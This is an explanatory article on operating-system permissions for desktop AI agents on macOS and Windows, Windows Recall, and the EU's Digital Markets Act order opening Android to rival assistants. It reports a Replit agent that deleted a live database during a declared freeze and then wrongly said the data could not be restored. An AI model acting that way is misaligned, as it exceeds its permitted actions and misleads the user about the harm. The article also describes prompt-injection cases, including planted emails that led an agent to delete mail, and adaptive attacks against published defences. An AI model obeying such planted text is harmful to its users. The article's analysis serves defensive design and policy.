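Private Cloud Compute limits what a server can do with data that leaves the device. But an AI agent on a desktop computer poses a problem before any data leaves, because it may have access to nearly all of its user's data.

Phones have kept each app's files separate from the start. On a desktop computer, a program can usually open any file its user can. That was tolerable when programs mostly did what their developers had written. An agent chooses its actions as it works, partly based on text it has just read. In 2026, both Apple and Microsoft put new limits on how much of the user's access an agent inherits.

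### What an agent can do with its user's rights

Suppose a freelance illustrator asks an agent on her computer to sort a year of invoices for her tax return. The agent needs only one folder, but if it runs with her full rights, it can also open a document where she keeps passwords, or delete her drawings. If one of the invoices contains a prompt injection telling the agent to email the whole folder to a stranger, it may do so. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents normally run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, whether the output follows from the user's request or from a web page.

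Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured the risk from planted text in August 2025 before it let a first group of customers use an agent in the Chrome browser. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that security required the user to delete messages, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. Extra safeguards cut the rate to 11.2%. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, and said this was still a meaningful risk. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who got planted text in front of 10,000 agents would succeed with about 100 of them.

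Low attack success rates can also be misleading, because real attackers adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adjusted their methods to each one. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

Agents can do damage without any attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit. Although he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. In response, Replit began automatically separating live databases from development databases, so that preventing a repeat would not depend on the agent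 following instructions.

Personal agents often have much wider access than Lemkin's had. OpenClaw, the best known of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, can work with its user's files, email, calendar and online accounts. It accumulated more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities, five of them critical, within months of its release in November 2025. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for it. Popular software attracts more people looking for flaws, so the count doesn't prove that OpenClaw is less secure than its rivals, but it does mean that attackers had many possible ways into a program with that much access.

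### Why an enforced limit is stronger than an instruction

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that the model could misread or ignore, while Replit's remedy worked outside the model. Li and colleagues explain the difference with three criteria that the security researcher James Anderson set out in 1972 for any component that controls access: nothing can bypass it, nothing can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works.

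An instruction that tells the illustrator's agent to open only the invoices folder fails all three requirements. The agent can open other files without any check against the instruction. Later text can override it, as with the written instructions that Pirch and colleagues criticised. Nobody can inspect a large model and prove that it will obey. A file permission does much better, because the operating system checks each attempt to open a file, stores the rule where the agent can't edit it, and applies it the same way every time.

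Li and colleagues also checked agents for 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a true equivalent. Another 65 were missing, and most of those were protections. Thirteen experiments on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google confirmed most of the findings they tested. Some access checks covered one of an agent's tools but not everything the agent ran, so a user could easily believe that a limit was broader than it was.

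Limits outside the agent also have a weakness, which is that they don't take into account what the user wanted. Suppose the illustrator lets her agent read invoices and send email. It might send an invoice to her accountant because she asked it to, or to a thief because an attacker did. Both actions use the same two permissions, so the operating system can't tell them apart by permissions alone. Li and colleagues make a related criticism, that most existing defences confine the whole agent and leave its interior unprotected. A container can limit the damage from a successful attack but can't recognise one, so it helps most when the user grants the agent few permissions. If the illustrator's agent couldn't send email, for example, an attacker couldn't use it to email her invoices to anyone.

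### macOS 27 and other apps' data

Many Mac programs keep their data in a container, a folder reserved for that program or for a group of programs from the same developer. In macOS 15, the system asked the user for permission when a program tried to read another developer's container. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that macOS 27 refuses such attempts by default, without showing a dialog. The user can still allow access in the Privacy & Security settings, but no on-screen message directs them there.

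An agent sorting invoices therefore can't read the message history of an unrelated app unless its user has changed a setting. The same rule also breaks software that has nothing to do with AI, including tools that import data from a rival's app and some backup programs. If a developer sells one of two apps that shared data, the apps may lose that connection even though neither one's code has changed. For many of these cases, the article recommends a simpler form of permission, in which the user grants access to a file by selecting it in the standard file window.

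Apple also extended protection to some programs that don't use containers. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a developer who noticed that the Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the neighboring folder of the password manager MacPass. The developer traced the difference to a list of protected apps in macOS, which Apple apparently intended to update remotely. Readers of the blog complained that they could find no way to opt out, although people sometimes need to edit or restore files in a Firefox profile by hand.

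Apple thus chooses which programs get the protection and can leave out a password manager that needs it as much as a browser does. The same developer approved of a related change, in which Apple moved the record of the user's privacy choices to a place that programs with broad disk access can't modify. An agent with such access therefore can't give itself another permission by editing the record.

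### Whether an employer can grant control silently

Apple built its Accessibility functions for assistive technology such as screen readers, which must read other apps' windows and press their buttons for people who can't do so themselves. An agent that works through apps on the screen needs similar powers, and so do many of the security and monitoring tools that companies install.

Employers used to be able to grant this permission to programs on their Macs without asking the employee. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, a June 2026 guide to pre-release software, announced that macOS 27 would remove this ability. Employers could still propose permissions for an app, but the employee would see a single prompt when first opening it. The prompt would show the employer's name and reason, with Allow as the default button. Choosing Not Now would bring up the usual separate prompts.

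Developers objected in a thread on Apple's forum, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. One sold a security tool that could not work without the Accessibility permission. Another team, whose product read the title of the active window for "session analytics", complained that employees could decline. They added that a program running in the background has no moment at which a prompt would make sense.

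Testers at first found that macOS ignored the silent grants, and one test version did so while displaying them as valid. In later versions the grants worked again, but employees could now switch them off. An Apple engineer had written in the thread, "We really want the user to be in control here." The finished macOS 27 still let employees switch off the grants for ordinary apps.

The employer therefore sets this permission, and the employee can override it. Schoen's owner override would have given the employer the final say on a company laptop, because the employer would have held the owner's credentials. Apple's choice protects someone who doesn't want a program recording which windows they look at. It also lets an employee disable security software that protects colleagues and customers, sometimes without understanding what it does. Companies can still discipline the employee or block an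 unprotected Mac from their networks, so the override is weaker in practice than it looks in the settings.

### Full Disk Access in the macOS 27.3 test version

Full Disk Access lets an app read almost everything on a Mac. On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that it would add controls to this permission. It warned that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose people's files, emails, messages and browsing history, and that increasingly autonomous AI agents would increase the risk.

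Apple said Full Disk Access existed so that backup apps could work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that "nonsense" and listed the apps that had the permission on one MacBook, including launchers, a newsreader, Apple's own image editor and a football game from Apple's subscription service. Voorhees still thought Apple's concern about agents was well founded. When so many ordinary apps request a permission, people get used to granting it, so the request is a poor warning.

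In the second test version of macOS 27.3, which appeared on 16 November, Apple split the Device Control and Data Access setting in two. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) explains that an app with the old setting could send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. Accessibility is now only for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override is for programs that automate other apps. Under System & App Protection Override, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages.

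If the illustrator decides to give her agent Full Disk Access, the process is now much longer, as Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes it:

1. She adds the agent to the list in System Settings, where a notice says that the permission is only for apps such as backup and security software.
2. A dialog appears, and its default button lets her choose particular folders.
3. If she clicks Bypass System Protections instead, she has to click a red OK button for each type of data the agent could reach.
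4. She turns on Full Disk Access, enters her password and confirms the change.

Afterwards, a warning symbol stays next to the agent's name in the settings. An indicator also appears in the menu bar when an app uses the override to control another app.

Tsai, who develops Mac software, pointed out that an app could not tell macOS which folders it needed, or find out which ones the user had selected. Apple's support page advised people to contact the developer if they were unsure what to choose. Tsai also wanted a read-only option, which would suit the illustrator, since an agent that can only read her invoices can't corrupt them. Tsai quotes another developer, Kevin Grant, who doubted that apps would cope with every combination of permissions a user might grant or refuse.

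Apple has since dealt with part of this. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reported on 4 December that a feature called Private Folders lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders. When an app asks for the invoices folder by name, the user knows enough to decide whether to allow it.

People can still override Apple's advice and grant everything, but Apple decides which developers' apps can skip the new warnings. Developers of backup software and assistive technology can apply for an entitlement, an approval built into the app, that keeps the older, simpler process for new users. The new dialogs apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it, and the people who granted it never see Apple's explanation of the danger.

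### Consent and separate workspaces on Windows

Microsoft began testing a different approach in late 2025. A Windows 11 setting called experimental agentic features creates an agent workspace, a separate session in which an agent works while the user does other things. The agent has its own Windows account, so Windows can give it fewer rights than its user and record its actions separately. Microsoft's Copilot Actions was the first agent to use it.

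The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the PC. The administrator is usually the owner on a home computer and the IT department on a company laptop. Microsoft's documentation warned that text planted in a document could make an agent leak data or install malware. The warning was accurate, though some critics asked why a company would ship something it described that way.

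Microsoft's first documentation suggested that agents in the workspace would be able to read the user's personal folders. After complaints, Microsoft clarified in December 2025 that each agent would need the user's permission. The user could always allow access, be asked every time, or refuse. The choice applied to Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos as a group. The illustrator could refuse one agent and allow another, but she could not share her invoices without also sharing her pictures. The macOS 27.3 design is better on this point because it lets people choose a folder.

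### Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let developers run an agent, or only the code it produces, inside limits that Windows enforces. The reason, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), is that a model may write new and complicated code for every request, so developers can't predict what an agent will run. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that the containers became generally available in October.

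Microsoft's October post, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), states the principle that "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to change the website's files and read the live server's settings, but it should not change those settings. Without a container, it might edit the live server as the quickest way to finish, and break the site. With MXC, the developer lists the files and network addresses the agent may use, and whether it may write to them. The agent can't edit this list, and Windows blocks everything the list doesn't allow, whatever the agent tries.

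Such a policy, if written correctly, would have made it harder for Lemkin's agent to delete the database. A policy that granted write access to the live database for convenience would not have prevented the deletion.

Containers also vary in strength. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a range of options: isolating a single process, isolating a whole session, and using small virtual machines, which Microsoft was still planning in June. Stronger separation generally takes more memory and time, so a developer may reasonably choose a light container for a spelling tool and a heavier one for code downloaded from a stranger.

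Developers and employers write these policies. In October Microsoft said it would soon let companies manage the containers through Intune, its service for administering employees' devices. It also planned to mark agents' actions so that administrators could distinguish them from a person's. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow" for sensitive actions, which leaves the people who set up the agent to decide whether to require it.

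| Control | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other developers' app data, macOS 27 | Apple, which refuses by default | The user, in settings |
| Protected list of app folders, macOS 27 | Apple | Users report no opt-out |
| Accessibility on a company Mac, macOS 27 | The employer | The employee, who can switch it off |
| Full Disk Access, macOS 27.3 test version | Apple writes the warnings and default choice | The user |
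| Agent workspace, Windows 11 test feature | Microsoft, which leaves it off | An administrator of the PC |
| Personal folders, Windows 11 test feature | Microsoft, which makes each agent ask | The user, for each agent |
| Execution Containers, Windows 11 | The agent's developer or the employer | Whoever controls the policy |

Someone who installs a finished agent at home does not clearly fit in the last row. If the agent's developer used a container, the developer chose the limits. If not, the agent may run with all of the user's rights, because MXC works only for software that adopts it. An employer can require an agent to use MXC before buying it, but a home user would have to know that containers exist and find out whether the agent uses one.

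### Windows Recall

The permissions described so far mostly restrict other companies' software. Microsoft's Recall raised the question of who restricts the company that makes the operating system.

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall would save an image of the screen every few seconds, and on-device models would index the images so people could search their past activity by describing it. Microsoft emphasised that the images stayed on the PC. It planned to turn Recall on by default.

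The images were stored on the PC but were still vulnerable. Before the release, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that other programs running under the user's account could read Recall's database. Malware on a PC could have collected months of the owner's messages, bank pages and documents at once. In June Microsoft made Recall opt-in, promised more encryption and then postponed the release.

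The redesign Microsoft described in September 2024 was much more secure. Recall encrypts the images with keys that the TPM protects, and processes them in an isolated area of memory. Users have to verify their identity with a face, fingerprint or PIN before opening the collection, and they can remove Recall completely. On company PCs, the employer decides whether Recall is available but can't start saving images on an employee's behalf. Like Palladium, the design uses isolated memory and sealed storage, but it mainly benefits the PC's owner.

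When Recall reached ordinary Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, it still relied on software to determine what not to save. Microsoft's filter was meant to block passwords, card numbers and similar data, but when the website Tom's Hardware tested it in December 2024, it missed a card number typed into a plain text document. People can also exclude particular apps and websites, but they have to think of each one beforehand.

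A user who opts in also can't consent for the people they talk to. A friend who sends a message that disappears after a day can't know whether the recipient's PC has stored a picture of it. In May 2025 the encrypted messaging app Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its window on Windows 11 by default, using a Windows function for stopping people from copying films. Signal said Microsoft had left it no other option, since Windows gave messaging apps no dedicated way to keep their contents out of Recall. That July the browser Brave also blocked Recall by default, using an exemption that Microsoft had created for private browsing windows.

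In 2003 Microsoft argued that the technology for enforcing a film studio's rules could also enforce a patient's. Signal did something very similar when it used Windows' copy-protection function to keep its messages out of Recall, Microsoft's own feature. The block was clumsy. Signal warned that it could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, so some blind users had to choose between reading their messages and keeping them out of screenshots. Anyone can turn it off in Signal's settings, including the recipient of a disappearing message, and it works only as long as Microsoft maintains the copy-protection function. A dedicated way for apps to exclude their windows from Recall would have protected the same messages without blocking ordinary screenshots.

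### What the documents leave undetermined

Researchers outside Microsoft could criticise Recall in detail because they had early copies to examine. More often, people have to rely on what the vendor publishes. Chung and Badhe audited four features to see how much people can learn from that material: Apple's on-device Foundation Models, Private Cloud Compute, Google's AICore, which runs its Gemini Nano model on Android, and Recall.

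Their method begins with six kinds of privacy failure, then scores each feature on five dimensions. It grades the evidence for each score separately, so readers can see when a good score rests on thin evidence. It also records neighbouring routes by which data or authority could pass into or out of the feature. The evidence came from the companies' own public documents.

All four features reached level 1 on two of the dimensions, because the documents described their boundaries only coarsely. On another dimension, Chung and Badhe could not determine a score for any of the four, which they attribute to "unresolved workflow mediation". This concerns what happens when an assistant gathers information from one app and acts on it in another, which is when text planted in an invoice would do its harm. The documents may say that an index is encrypted or that a model runs locally without explaining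 what checks the assistant as it moves between apps.

A protection scored as undetermined may still exist, because Apple or Microsoft may have good controls that they haven't described. A feature with excellent documents could also contain a serious flaw. The method is at an early stage. When Chung and Badhe compared two assessment records of 20 items each, they found ambiguities about notice to users, how long data is kept, who is responsible for a route and who is accountable. Another team could therefore score the same documents differently.

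They also propose a minimal record of events that would help companies compare a feature's behaviour across releases. This would be valuable when an update adds a permission, but the record would need protection because a log of an assistant's actions can reveal a lot about its user.

### Prompt fatigue

Many of these designs rely on a person reading a dialog and answering sensibly, and people often don't. Felt and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions Android then displayed before installing an app. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

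Agents make this harder by asking for permission so often. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts. Many of those approvals were probably right, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. But someone who has correctly clicked Allow forty times in a morning is unlikely to study the next request closely, and one careless approval is enough for the planted text to work.

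The design of a warning can change behaviour. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland*. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with 33% for Firefox users. One possible reason is that Firefox remembered exceptions, so its users saw the same warning less often.

Apple's 2026 changes make some permissions easier to grant and others harder. Its guide for employers says that badly timed prompts lead to "incorrect choices", so Apple combines them into one prompt with Allow as the default. For Full Disk Access, it adds clicks and makes the narrower choice the default. These changes are consistent if an employer's app is usually safe and a stranger's agent may not be. In both cases Apple designs the prompt to favor the answer it thinks is probably right. This is reasonable for a warning,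 but it gives the company considerable influence over which software people trust.

People also stop noticing indicators that are always on. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that early testers complained they could not dismiss the new menu-bar reminder. One found it "super annoying" for window managers, which arrange windows on the screen and so use the permission all day. If a harmless tool keeps the reminder lit, people won't notice when an agent triggers it.

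Containers can reduce how often an agent asks for permission. Anthropic said in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to approved files and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The agent can work within those limits without asking, and it prompts the user only before a step that would take it outside them. For the illustrator, making one decision about one folder at the start would be safer and easier than approving a long series of steps.

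### Whether the vendor's own assistant faces the same limits

The new Mac dialogs apply to agents such as Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, notes that Apple's Siri AI has comparable reach without going through the same steps or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. He has some sympathy for the argument that Apple benefits from discouraging people from giving its competitors this access. But he prefers the new system because people who distrust a company can now confine its agent to a few folders instead of avoiding it. If people do this, the warnings could help Apple's rivals, provided their apps work properly with limited access.

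Apple has a partial defence. Permissions protect people from software makers they have no reason to trust, but Mac users already have to trust Apple, which writes the code that enforces every permission, including any setting meant to block Apple's own access. Siri AI also sends its larger requests to Private Cloud Compute, whose software outsiders can inspect, while a rival's agent may send the same files to an ordinary server.

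But permissions also protect people when planted text misleads an honest company's agent. Siri reads the same emails and web pages as its rivals, and Apple's trustworthiness doesn't make the model immune to planted text. This risk is the strongest reason for narrow access, and it applies equally to the vendor's own assistant.

Microsoft has a mixed record on restricting its own AI features. It put Copilot Actions in the agent workspace, under the restrictions it wrote for other companies' agents, but Recall could see every app whose developers had not found a way to hide it. The European Union has begun to give rival assistants on phones a legal right to some of the access that vendors reserve for their own assistants.

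Apple could put Siri AI in the same settings list, with the same choice of folders and the same indicator when it controls another app. The illustrator would still rely on Apple to enforce her choice, but she could give Siri access to the invoices but not the rest of the disk, and compare what each assistant on her Mac is allowed to access.

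## The European Union's dispute with Google and Apple over rival assistants

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law, lets Apple give Siri AI better access than other companies' assistants on a Mac, but not on an iPhone or iPad. The law places special duties on gatekeepers, large platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. These duties apply only to products that the European Commission has designated. Those include Apple's iOS and iPadOS, Google's Android, and Microsoft's Windows for PCs, but not Apple's macOS.

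In 2026 the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act to order Google to open Android to rival assistants. Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones that year and blamed the same law.

### Article 6(7) and its exception

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to provide interoperability, which means letting other companies use the same operating-system features as its own services, for free and just as effectively. If Gemini, Google's assistant, can detect its wake word while the screen is off, other assistants must be able to detect theirs.

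As an exception, the article lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. The gatekeeper has to justify these measures, so a general claim that rivals are dangerous is not enough.

Much of the dispute depends on what "integrity" covers. A rival assistant that corrupts the operating system clearly damages its integrity. But if the assistant reads a user's messages with her permission and then sends them to a thief, the operating system may still be working as designed. A narrow reading of the exception would leave that danger to privacy and cybersecurity law, while a broad one would let the gatekeeper guard against it.

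A gatekeeper that breaks the DMA risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The order to Google carried no fine because it was a specification decision, which sets out how a gatekeeper must comply without ruling on whether it has broken the law. The Commission has six months to reach such a decision, consults the public on a draft, and issues legally binding measures. Google's duty to comply with Article 6(7) on Android predates the order and took effect on 7 March 2024.

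### How an assistant becomes hard to replace

If the cook uses the phone's built-in assistant because no other can order dinner by voice, after a year it will have stored her usual dish, her address and which of her friends can't eat peanuts. If the phone's maker then opened the system to all assistants, she would still have to give a rival this information before it became as useful.

The law firm in Anderson's example had a similar problem with its clients' documents. An assistant also influences other businesses, since it can choose the delivery app, and perhaps the restaurant, when the cook asks for "something spicy". Developers have a reason to make their apps work first with the assistant that brings them the most orders, which makes that assistant even more useful.

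These effects build up over time, so a late remedy may achieve little. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, argues that rival AI providers need access equivalent to the gatekeeper's and that securing it requires regulation. It prefers the DMA to ordinary competition cases because the law's duties apply in advance, whereas a case can take a decade to produce a remedy. The Commission's case over Google's shopping service, for example, opened in 2010 and reached final judgment in 2024.

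There is less evidence that opening the system will be enough. The Commission's Q&A cites a Mozilla report that Firefox use on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA led Apple to offer users a choice of browser. This suggests defaults matter, but Firefox started from a small share, and choosing a browser from a list is much simpler than moving to a new assistant.

The order to Google also leaves phone makers free to preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for that placement. A rival assistant no longer has to be the default to get access to the system, but its developer still has to persuade people to install it.

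An economic argument against requiring free access is that a company gains less from inventing a feature if competitors can use it on the same day. Google would still have some incentive to invent, because it would profit from a better assistant and from selling Android phones with more to offer. But a gatekeeper could respond by keeping new features out of Europe, as Apple did.

### What Google must open

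About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. When the Commission issued its order on 16 July 2026, Gemini could do several things on those phones that user-installed assistants could not. It could respond to a wake word at any time, read what was on the screen, suggest a flight number when someone asked for it in a message, and work through another app's screens to place an order.

The order covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require rivals to obtain certification first.

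| Feature | What a rival assistant gains | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Opens over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on wake word | Responds even when the display is off | No |
| Central access to app data on the phone | Searches data that apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offers suggestions without being asked | Yes |
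| Ambient data | Receives live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration | Uses functions such as "send a message", including in some Google apps | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operates another app in a separate window | Yes |
| System integration | Changes settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Gets the same performance from them as Google's own services | No |
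| The rival's own on-device models | Runs them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keeps working when the user is doing something else | No |

Users must consent before an assistant gets any of this. According to the table, Google may also require a certificate from an assistant that wants to dim the screen, but not from one that wants a live feed from the microphone and camera. The Commission attributes the restrictions to the sensitivity of the features, but a microphone is sensitive too. One possible reason for the difference is that any Android app can already ask to use the microphone, and users have some experience of deciding whether to allow it. They have much less experience of an assistant that operates their other apps.

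Some accounts give a different number of features, such as Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary on the decision, *Keeping the Gate* (2026), which counts twelve. It starts from the thirteen in the Commission's April draft and removes one that would have let any app contribute proactive suggestions. It keeps access to Google's own apps as a separate feature, which it says the Commission renamed "features for access to resources". In the Commission's explanation of the decision, however, that phrase is the heading for three other features, and access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and other Google apps is part of structured integration. The two counts therefore seem to describe the same obligations.

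Google must include the changes in Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. It has an extra year, until Android 19 or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. The Wolters Kluwer commentary applies the later date to wake words generally, but the Commission limits it to simultaneous use. From 2027 the cook should be able to use a wake word with one rival assistant, and from 2028 she could call one assistant for recipes and another for work.

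Google has to make the features work on other manufacturers' phones as well as its own Pixels. The Commission says the order will not make phones more expensive, because it covers only what each device can already do. Manufacturers will not have to add the chip needed for always-on listening to phones that lack it. The order ties the changes to Android 18, so people whose phones never receive that version will probably see little benefit.

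### What certification may demand

The final decision allows Google to limit the five restricted features to assistants certified as meeting privacy, security and integrity standards. The draft measures of April 2026 had no such certification scheme. Google may not add commercial conditions, such as a licence for its apps. This is an improvement on the certification of Android phones, which GrapheneOS says depends on commercial terms.

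The criteria allow Google to require that an assistant have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously. Google may also ask whether the assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". It may examine the developer's reputation, including whether the company keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and has procedures for testing its assistant.

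The criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, but these examples are hard to apply precisely. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 malicious instructions in web pages and the assistant obeys 10 of them. Anthropic considered a similar rate a meaningful risk for its browser agent, but a certifier might reasonably accept it for an assistant that can only order groceries. Google has to turn "adequately" into a test, and its choice of test could determine which companies pass.

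Either Google or an independent certifier can assess an assistant. Using a certifier would help a company that does not want to show an unreleased product to its largest competitor. But Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. The assessor must finish within four weeks of receiving the application.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant is engaging in practices that could cause severe and immediate harm to users. Google needs some power of this kind so that it can act quickly if, for example, an assistant is emptying people's bank accounts. The Wolters Kluwer commentary objects that the decision does not specify how strong the evidence must be, and compares the power to Google's existing ability to disable apps remotely, which has sometimes disabled harmless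 ones. It is also unclear how the wording applies to an honest developer whose assistant follows planted instructions. The assistant may harm its users severely, but it is debatable whether the developer is "engaging in practices" by failing to prevent this.

### One application in 2027

Suppose a small company in Ghent makes an assistant for people with poor eyesight. Its customers want to order groceries by voice, but their supermarkets' apps publish no functions that an assistant can call. The company therefore needs screen automation.

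Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027. The company can check whether they define "adequately hardened" and send comments. Google must publish the final terms by 1 May and accept applications from that day. If the company applies immediately, it should have a decision by 29 May.

Even a certified assistant may have to wait for the feature, because Google has until 1 August to release it, about nine weeks after the certification decision. Google must let developers test the new functions before they reach the public. If the assistant fails on 29 May, its developers could spend five weeks fixing the problem and apply again by 4 July, the last day that guarantees an answer by 1 August, assuming Google's terms allow a second application so soon.

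The company might be refused certification however well its assistant performs in testing. The assistant does only one job, and the certifier could decide that it lacks the "advanced reasoning capabilities" expected of an AI assistant. The Commission has provided a separate process for services that do not use AI, but this assistant uses AI. A sensible certifier would not exclude a useful tool for being too limited, but the published criteria would allow it.

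After a refusal, the company could appeal to the body that Google appoints, complain to the Commission, or go to a national court. The four-week limit covers the assessment, so a slow appeal could still keep the assistant off the market while people are first trying alternatives to Gemini.

If all goes well, a customer in Ghent will be able to install a rival assistant, give it permission and ask for her usual groceries. The assistant will open the supermarket app in a separate window and place the order while she does something else. By then, Gemini will have been the only assistant with this ability for more than a year after the Commission's order.

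### Google as the judge of its competitors

The Commission had taken a stricter position with Apple. In March 2025 it issued two specification decisions on iOS and iPadOS. The first covered nine features used by connected devices, so that people could, for example, see iPhone notifications with pictures on another company's smartwatch or pair other companies' headphones as easily as Apple's. The second set out how Apple had to handle developers' requests for interoperability.

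In its decision on connected devices, the Commission wrote that gatekeepers could not have discretion to choose who benefits from Article 6(7). It said lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, but had settled on integrity alone. It also rejected the argument that other companies can't be trusted simply because they are not the gatekeeper. The Commission considered trust a subjective judgement that nobody outside the gatekeeper could verify.

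Google's certification scheme seems to allow much of what the Commission refused Apple. It covers privacy and security as well as integrity, and it involves examining the developer's reputation and judging each applicant separately. The Wolters Kluwer commentary calls this a "blatant contradiction" and suggests that the Commission may have decided that AI agents are more dangerous than headphones and watches.

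That explanation is persuasive. A smartwatch only displays a notification, whereas an assistant with screen automation can open the banking app and act on the notification, even if it contains planted instructions. Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, because the user can't find out how well the assistant resists planted text, while an expert who tests it can at least make an estimate.

This is a strong case for screening assistants, but it doesn't justify giving Google so much control over the screening. Google makes Gemini and will lose users if its competitors succeed. Without making an obviously dishonest decision, it could set a test that Gemini happens to pass easily, or find weaknesses in every rival's assistant, since all current assistants have some.

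The Commission could have given itself the power to approve certifiers and appoint the appeal body. It might have hesitated because few organisations can test AI agents well, and Google knows Android better than any of them. A less disruptive change would be to require Google to put Gemini through the same tests and publish the results. If Gemini followed planted instructions 2% of the time, Google could hardly reject a rival for doing so 1% of the time. Google may be willing to publish its results voluntarily if it expects Gemini to do well.

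Google also has a good reason to restrict assistants that would harm its customers, who might blame Android. Its draft terms should give an early indication of how it weighs this against its interest in Gemini. A requirement that a capable small company could meet in a few weeks would be reassuring, while one that needs Google's budget would suggest that the screening protects Gemini.

### Checking whether access is equal

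Someone also has to check whether certified rivals get the same quality of access as Gemini. In the April draft, the Commission often told Google to provide an application programming interface (API), a published set of functions that other software can call. In the final decision, it more often describes the result Google must achieve.

The requirement for wake words, for example, changed between the draft and the final version. A phone listens for a wake word with a small sound model that runs on a low-power chip, and each assistant has to register its own model. The draft required Google to create or open an API for this. The final version requires Google to let rivals register a model, by whatever means. Outsiders can easily test an API by calling it, but under the final wording the Commission may have to compare how the assistants behave.

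If Gemini responded in 0.3 seconds and a rival took 0.9, people calling the rival from across the kitchen might think it hadn't heard them, even though its wake word worked. Somebody would have to measure the delay and determine whether Android or the rival's own software caused it. According to an earlier Wolters Kluwer commentary, the 2025 Apple decision gave specific speed figures for a Wi-Fi feature, but the Android draft set no comparable target for wake words.

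Describing the result has advantages too. Google would break a rule about results if it published an API that was too slow to be useful. AI features change quickly, so a detailed technical order might soon be out of date.

The public will see less of Google's progress than the Commission proposed in its April draft, which would have required a public version of every implementation report, including monthly ones. Google must now automatically supply a public version only of the final report on each feature, and the Commission must ask for the others. *Keeping the Gate* presents this as a loss because rivals could have read the reports and pointed out problems. The Commission will now have to do more of the checking itself during the two years in which Google must report to it regularly.

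Google's developer verification programme could add another requirement for rival assistants. Its first phase excludes the EU, and the Commission says it is considering the plan and Google's reasons for it. If Google extends the programme to the EU, a company that distributes an assistant from its own website could have to register as a developer as well as obtain a certificate for the restricted features.

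### Google's objections and its court challenge

Google responded to the July order in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. It said that AI assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers playing "a key role in vetting them", and that the order would grant outside apps powerful permissions without that safeguard.

The arrangement Google describes works for an assistant that a phone maker has chosen to build in or promote, but the Commission was mainly concerned with assistants that users install themselves. Under the old arrangement, a small company in Ghent would have had to persuade Samsung or another manufacturer before the company's customers could fully use its assistant.

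Google also understates what the decision allows when it warns about missing safeguards. Google can require certification for five of the most powerful features, and it has a large part in running that certification. The warning is more convincing for the other features, especially continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. Users must consent on the same terms as they do for Google's own services, but someone who trusts Google with this access may not realise that an unfamiliar app is asking for just as much.

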